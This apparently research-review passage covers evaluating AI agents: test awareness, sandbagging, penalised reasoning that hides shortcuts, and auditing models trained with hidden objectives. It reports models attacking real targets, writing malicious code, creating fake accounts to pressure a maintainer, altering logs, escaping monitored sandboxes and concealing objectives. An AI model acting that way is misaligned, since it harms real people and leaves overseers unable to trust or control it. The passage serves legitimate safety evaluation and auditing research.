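Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the other layouts, where the lava is just as deadly. One agent always takes a safe path, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the safe agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky agent 0.008%. In the other layouts, the safe agent failed 0.024% of the time and the risky agent 48.4%.

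The second demonstration used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer with the label "REFUSE" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "COMPLY" when they announced ordinary use. Training took a few hundred steps on a single graphics processor. On new questions with the same two announcements, the model gave the right label every time.

The agent did far worse when the announcements used different words. Across 2,880 rephrased cases, it chose the right label in only 15.9% and produced no valid label in two thirds. It refused in 32% of the cases that described an evaluation and 35% of those that described ordinary use, so it had learned to respond to two pieces of text rather than to recognize evaluations in general.

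This shows that someone can install such a switch in a small model, but not that ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro offers the model only as proof that such a case exists.

### How often models suspect a test

Large commercial models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

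An evaluator would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use to interpret the 96%. If that rate were 90%, the suspicion would barely help the model distinguish evaluation from ordinary use, and behaviour that depended only on the suspicion could differ by at most six percentage points between the two settings. If the rate were 10%, the difference could be as large as 86 points.

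A model can also consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audits try to measure when it does act on it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and another model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links awareness of a test to a particular choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

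The objection in that post is that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have carried out, or agree to one because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Both would count towards the 43%, but they have opposite implications for how the model behaves when it isn't being tested. The 96% and the 43% come from different tests, so we can't infer from them that Mythos 5.2 acts on slightly under half of its suspicions.

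### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote much less reasoning once it told them a monitor was watching. The shorter reasoning makes the agents harder to study, but it doesn't show that they acted differently.

A serious incident in July 2026 gives more direct evidence about actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts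 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real harm.

A belief that the targets were simulated can't explain all of Mythos 5's attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to test whether this belief could excuse the model. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

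Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that suspects a test may behave well just to look good, but that motive can't explain bad behaviour.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. An agent that behaves worse when it thinks it is in a simulation can therefore damage real systems.

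Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the improvement. Researchers can't settle this by comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't, because a contrived scenario may both arouse suspicion and offer unusual temptations. They would have to vary the model's suspicion while keeping the scenario the same.

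They could try to do that by planting beliefs through training, as in the reward-seeking experiments. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated those experiments on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect that Apollo Research had found in o3.

### Low scores and sandbagging

An agent that recognizes a test can also do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Agent 2's 71.0% on H might therefore reflect the limit of its ability, carelessness or an intention to look weak. These explanations predict different responses to a change in conditions:

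| Explanation | If the evaluator encourages more effort | After training on a few correct examples | On tasks that don't look like tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Little change | Little change | About the same score |
| Lack of effort | Higher score | Perhaps a higher score | About the same score |
| Intent | Depends on why it is holding back | A sudden rise, if training overrides the intention | Higher score |

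None of these signs is conclusive. A few correct examples can help an honest agent by showing it what kind of answer the evaluator wants, and tasks that don't look like tests may just be easier.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published the results of an auditing game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Even a good detection rate can leave an evaluator unsure about a particular model. Suppose a method flags 90% of sandbagging models and 10% of honest ones, and that one model in 20 is sandbagging. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 that are sandbagging and 95 that are not, so a flagged model would have only a 32% chance of being a sandbagger.

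The frequency of sandbagging therefore matters as much as the method. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems over two years. According to the law firm CMS's summary in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the report found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. The models tested are now at least about a year old, and the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for other behaviour because sandbagging is meant to avoid detection.

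An agent may also sandbag slightly across many tasks, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls "diffuse sandbagging" and treats as a separate threat. Suppose an agent that could score 70% deliberately scores 68%. In practice, nobody knows an agent's ability to within two points, but even an evaluator who knew the 70% exactly would need about 2,100 tasks for the shortfall to reach twice the typical error due to chance.

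Google DeepMind researchers have tried to avoid the question of intent by showing that a model lacks the skills needed to deceive its developers. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out its situation and get around oversight. The researchers argue that if a model fails these tests, it very likely couldn't scheme successfully. They made this argument about the Gemini models of the time.

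That case is much harder to make for a model that suspects a test 96% of the time. Models have also become better at avoiding detection. The AI Security Institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are meant to restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that when Mythos 5.2 attempted this in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

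### When trainers penalize written reasoning

If scores may mislead, an evaluator can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Much of the evidence about whether models suspect they are being measured comes from this reasoning. But written reasoning is also behaviour, and training can change it without changing the actions that follow.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

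| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted the suspicious words would have concluded the model was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts in its reasoning. But if the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

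In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in the affected run, since otherwise mentions should have declined in both. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training penalized certain words and so made it use them less. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

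Models also depend less on writing out their reasoning than they used to. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student in school competitions about 40 minutes. No model the AI Security Institute had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It is unknown how often they do this without being told to.

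A lack of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than it was. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Evaluators can also overlook an ability because they have no test for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any other current model, but Cheng points out that the test that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

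### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to give the model realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. This should work because, by Santos-Grueiro's corollary, the less a model can learn about its setting, the less its behaviour can depend on it.

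However, realistic tests can be dangerous. Internet access makes a test more like ordinary use, but it also let Mythos 5 reach real people. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. An evaluator can simulate the internet instead, but the simulation must be convincing in every detail the model might check, and a more capable model can check more details.

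If a model could not tell tests from ordinary use, one that behaves well only under observation would have to behave well all the time, but one that is reckless whenever it might be in a simulation would always be reckless. Realistic tests would at least let an evaluator find out which kind of model they have.

### Evidence from ordinary use

Evaluators can also examine what an agent does when nobody has set up a test. For Agent 3, they could run both sets of tests on 100 patches from its ordinary work. The score on H would again be about 71%, but the score on V would be about 96% instead of 58%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

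This works only if the evaluator can judge the work afterwards, and detecting rare misbehaviour requires a very large sample. If evaluators check 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the agent misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000. If their check catches only half of misbehaviour, that upper limit rises to one in 500.

Searches of existing records can also miss cases. Anthropic first looked for break-ins among some 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three. It later discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic reports that this review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The search could still have missed whatever Claude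 models tend to overlook.

An agent may also interfere with the records. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter their own activity logs. The attempts were visible in the agents' written reasoning, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

An agent may also expect to be observed during ordinary use. A model that knows its developers monitor it may behave as it would in a test until it meets a situation in which it expects no one to look. Evidence from inside the model could help, because a suspicion of being watched can affect a choice without being visible in the model's actions or writing. Anthropic's audits already use such evidence, but its *Risk Report* still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

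## Tests on models whose objective is known

An evaluator who infers an agent's objective usually has no known answer to check the inference against. Researchers can create a case with a known answer by training a model to have a particular objective, then asking investigators who haven't been told the objective to identify it.

### Teaching a model to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, did this at Anthropic in 2025. The researchers wanted a chatbot that does whatever it believes reward models (the AI systems that score answers in training) rate highly, even when it knows that users would dislike the result. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in three stages:

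1. They invented an Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model on about 520,000 documents set in a world where this study was real. On a multiple-choice quiz about the study, the probability it gave to the right answers rose from 42% to 90%.
2. They trained it on about 74,000 answers to ordinary requests, more than half of which exploited at least one of 47 errors. They filtered out conversations in which any of the other five could have applied.
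3. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploiting the 47 errors and to penalize it heavily for talking about such errors.

The third stage made the model less likely to reveal its objective. When another AI system tried to trick it into doing so, the model discussed reward models' errors in 39% of its answers before this stage and 3% afterwards.

The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity. The starting rates are above zero because any chatbot sometimes does these things by chance.

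| | The 47 errors used in training | The five held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

### Why the held-out errors matter

A model that had picked up 47 separate habits would have no reason to acquire five more, such as ending its poems with a verse about the poem or closing legal discussions by telling people to call 911 if they have witnessed a crime. A model that aims to score well with reward models would do these things too, because it has read that reward models score them highly. Either explanation accounts for the 47 errors, but only the objective accounts for the other five, so the rise from 17% to 45% is good evidence of an objective.

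The rise also depended on the documents. When the researchers skipped the first stage, exploitation of the held-out errors reached only 20%. A few example answers exploited held-out errors despite the filter, so the documents might only have made it easier to learn from those answers. But the behaviour still spread to the held-out errors in a version trained without example answers. Reinforcement learning could have contributed directly, since it rewarded answers that exploited a held-out error if they also exploited one of the 47.

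A second test used errors that appeared nowhere in training. The researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which said that reward models favor code blocks, and asked about a different article, on solar panels. The model sometimes put its answer in a code block. To check whether it would follow any preference it read about, they also tried articles that attributed the same preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. During training, the model became more likely to follow the preferences of reward models than those of the other groups. Some of this increase also occurred without the documents, and the researchers could not explain why.

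Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including new ones. By that definition, the model's known objective is itself inferred from its behaviour, yet the model exploited the held-out errors in fewer than half of the cases where it could have.

### The auditing game

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The organizers planned to point out one of the held-out errors, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem. To succeed, a team had to trace this habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the 52 errors.

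| Team | Training data | Access to the model | What led to the answer | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Full, with sparse autoencoders | An internal feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Yes | Full, with sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then an internal feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Yes | Full, without sparse autoencoders | Leaked phrases, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
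| 4 | No | Prompts and answers only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features were active. One was also active on the invented documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the texts the team had received.

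Marks and colleagues later found that they could have reached the documents more easily. A search for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence ranked one of them 20th, without using the model. But the autoencoder could also link the documents to an answer that merely exploited an error, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, which the search usually failed to do.

Before the game, a researcher with the same full access as Teams 1 and 2 spent nine hours on a prototype and did not find its objective.

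### What the fourth team lacked

Team 4 found less than 15% of the behaviours and never identified their cause. It could not rule out that someone had trained the model to show each behaviour separately. The training data would have helped rule this out, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a model could show all 52 behaviours without having the objective of getting high scores from reward models.

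Team 3 also used only prompts and answers in practice, so the training data probably mattered more than access to the model's internals. But the game isn't reliable evidence of this, because it had only four teams, which differed in size and background.

Team 4 could have settled the question from the model's behaviour if it had known what to test. The experiment with news articles needs only prompts, and it distinguishes a model that follows reward models from one with a list of habits. But an investigator has to think of reward models before designing it.

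Team 3 got that idea by writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue, a technique called prefilling. The opening looked like a private note about what the model should remember not to mention. In 11% of the continuations, the model mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them. Techniques like this work by getting a model to reveal what it has read, so their success is little evidence of whether an investigator could infer the objective from the model's choices.

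### A replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using the same documents. They replaced the second and third stages with training on pairs of answers, which taught the model to prefer the answer that exploited more errors. The model then exploited the held-out errors more often as well. When they trained it only on the higher-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors less often than it had after training on the documents.

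The test with news articles gave a much weaker result. Claude's tendency to favour reward models over the other groups had grown by 11 percentage points, but Llama's grew only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. Llama may therefore have learned to exploit the errors described in the invented study rather than to do whatever reward models score highly. Either objective would explain its behaviour on the five held-out errors.

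Techniques for making the model leak its objective also stopped working. Marks and colleagues had asked Claude to continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed important information about the errors. After Llama was trained to be secretive, the rate was close to zero. Sheshadri and colleagues did find an internal feature that was active when the model exploited many different errors, for example by quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending films. In the original Llama, the same feature was active mainly on scientific and technical text. They did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether investigators would have understood what the feature meant.

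*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives possible next words before and after training. In a model with the same 52 planted beliefs, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language involved in one of the errors). "AI" was also near the top, which hints at what the errors have in common. These words are useful leads, but an investigator would still have to work out why the model favours them.

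### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One model and four teams are too few to compare methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI system investigate them. Some behaviours were easy to see, such as flattering every user, while others appeared only in certain circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

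For each behaviour, some models were trained on 40,000 documents describing it, and others on 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. The gentler method only showed the model good answers to probing questions, and the harsher one also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching and two kinds of secrecy training gives the 56 models.

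The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
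| Continuing ordinary text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning they use only prompts and answers. White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, sometimes helped. On average, five of them raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the gentler secrecy training. With the harsher training, they lowered success by three or four percentage points.

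The investigator's success depended about as much on how a model had learned its behaviour as on the tools. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the gentler secrecy training, and 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the harsher training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

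The difference is clearest for the best tool, which has a model continue ordinary text. It succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its rate on the other half must have been about 31%. Continuing text suits models trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour, so the tool's high score is weak evidence that it would expose a behaviour nobody had written about.

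### Evidence that investigators failed to use

A tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the investigator often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask a model to continue ordinary text, it never did.

Misleading evidence was another cause. Models that the researchers had altered to be more honest often produced false confessions of faults, which the investigator then investigated. Investigators who read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 of 64 using ordinary chat. The summaries did help investigators detect agreement with users who were wrong, which they found in 41 runs instead of 17.

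Even with relevant evidence, the investigator often failed to think of the right explanation. One model wrote programs that just returned the answers to known tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

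Some tools succeeded because their output gave the investigator ideas about what to test. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no white-box tool helped. When the investigator had the model write messages as if it were the user, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. When the model had been given the gentler secrecy training, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on the other.

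AuditBench mostly tests whether an investigator can find a behaviour, which is easier than finding its cause. The answer "flatters every user" would count as correct whether the model's objective is to please people, its objective is to get a high score, or the flattery is just a habit.

### Computing the reward behind a trained model

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to look for an objective without relying on an investigator's hunches. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), an early attempt, applied it to language models trained with human feedback and recovered reward functions that approximated the original ones. Models trained on the recovered rewards were often at least as good at avoiding toxic language as the original models. The results depended on model size and, as usual with this method, different reward functions could explain the same behavior.

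Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers before and after training. They start from a version of the maximum entropy formula in which training makes high-reward answers more probable:

P_after(y | x) = P_before(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, R is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the difference in reward between two answers is

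R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = ln(P_after(y | x) / P_before(y | x)) − ln(P_after(y′ | x) / P_before(y′ | x))

The method estimates what training added and leaves out any preference the agent already had. For example, Agent 1 picks the V patch in 92% of conflict cases. If it picked at random before training, the reward for the V patch exceeds the reward for the H patch by ln(0.92/0.5) − ln(0.08/0.5), or 2.44, the same as the log-odds calculated earlier. If it already picked the V patch 80% of the time, the difference is only 1.06.

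Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. To avoid this, the researchers train a network to solve a simpler problem. It sees five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and has to pick out the trained model's answer. It gives each answer a score, R, and the probability that answer i is the right one is

exp(R_i) / (exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_5))

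If the formula for training holds, the scores that make the network most accurate are the rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. They used two measures of success:

- **Agreement with the known reward.** The rank correlation between the recovered reward and the known one was 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the detailed results it is the maximum.) When the two rewards compared a pair of answers, they preferred the same one 84% to 88% of the time.
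- **Retraining.** The researchers trained the earlier model again, this time on the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

In one comparison, the known reward averaged 2.15 before training and 4.55 after it. Retraining on the recovered reward reached 4.41, while imitating the trained model's answers reached 3.78. A standard method that learns from pairs of answers without producing a separate reward function reached 4.52. Copying the behaviour accurately therefore doesn't require an explicit account of the objective, but recovering a reward has the advantage that researchers can examine it.

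The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into features that a language model could describe. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, 22 features accounted for the problem, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. The strength of such features also helped to detect reward hacking. When a hacked answer was paired with a normal one, the hacked answer ranked higher 86% to 91% of the time. But the researchers needed 100 to 500 examples of the hacking to find the features, so the method is less useful for problems nobody has noticed.

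### Describing the reward in words

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, aim for a short list of objectives in plain English, each with a weight. Their program, Obj-Disco, needs copies of the model saved throughout training and the reward for each answer. It builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts where the objectives found so far predict the reward badly.
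2. A language model reads how the answers to these prompts changed during training and suggests objectives that might explain the change.
3. The program selects the suggestion that most improves the prediction.
4. Other language models check that the description is clear enough to score answers by, and the program checks that the scores follow a smooth trend over training.

To measure success, the researchers trained a new model on the weighted list and divided the true reward it earned by the true reward earned by the original trained model. The ratio exceeded 90% in every setting, including some in which they had built the true reward from three objectives of their own.

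Such a ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the scale used by Beigi and colleagues, a model with no further training would score 2.15/4.55, or 47%. Two different lists of objectives can also lead to similar rewards, so a high ratio doesn't show that the program found the right three.

The results were more modest in tests with people. Participants picked the right objective from four options 39.9% of the time when they saw example answers that the program had chosen to illustrate it. When the examples were chosen at random, they were right 25.5% of the time, about what they would achieve by guessing.

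Chen and colleagues also studied a reward model designed to encourage helpful answers. One of the program's lists of objectives gave a weight of 0.35 to greater clarity in practical advice and 0.08 to greater willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts. The program listed at least one undesirable objective in 20 of 34 trials. A simpler method that could choose only from 15 objectives written in advance did so in 15 trials, a difference that could be due to chance. A language model judged which objectives were undesirable, and because nobody had planted one, the results could not be checked against a known answer.

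### Does the model pursue the reward it was trained on?

A method can recover the training reward correctly and still mispredict the model's behavior. In the last stage of Marks and colleagues' experiment, the reward depended on 47 errors and gave nothing for the other five, yet the model exploited those five 45% of the time. A method that recovered this reward perfectly would give the five no weight and wrongly predict that the model would ignore them.

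Correlation with the training reward, the usual measure of success, can be lower for a more accurate result. Contrastive IRL works from a model's answers, so it might detect that the model had begun to exploit the held-out errors and give them a positive weight. That would describe the model more accurately but reduce the correlation. Obj-Disco fits its list to the reward itself, so it is better at showing what training encouraged than what the model learned.

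Retraining is a stronger test because it compares behaviour, but researchers would learn more by using the recovered reward to predict choices in conflict cases that were not used to calculate it, as Marks and colleagues did with the five held-out errors. Besides scores, an agent's written reasoning can also be evidence of motive. METR and Redwood Research used such reasoning as the basis for the motives they attributed to AI agents in an August 2026 incident investigation.

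### Planted and acquired objectives

An objective that researchers plant may be easier to find than one a model acquires in ordinary training. Marks and colleagues point out that their documents stated the objective explicitly, which probably made the model more likely to talk about it. An objective acquired through trial and error may not be written down anywhere. Searching the training data would then reveal much less, and the model might be unable to describe its objective.

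Planting a behaviour also leaves unusually clear traces in a model's weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a small part of the weight change from such training causes most of the change in behaviour. A tool that finds this part may work well on a planted behaviour but fail on one that developed gradually from many kinds of training.

Planted objectives may be harder to find in one respect, because researchers trained these models to resist questioning, while a model that acquired its objective by accident might admit to it. But a more capable model with a reason to hide its objective could hide it better than any model in these tests.

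More natural training would make the tests more realistic, but it would also make researchers less certain of the model's objective. Redwood Research's two test-editing models learned to cheat much as a model might in ordinary training, but nobody chose their objectives, so researchers have to infer them.

The tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An evaluator of a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden objective, so they need to know how often the same tools would report one in a model that has none.
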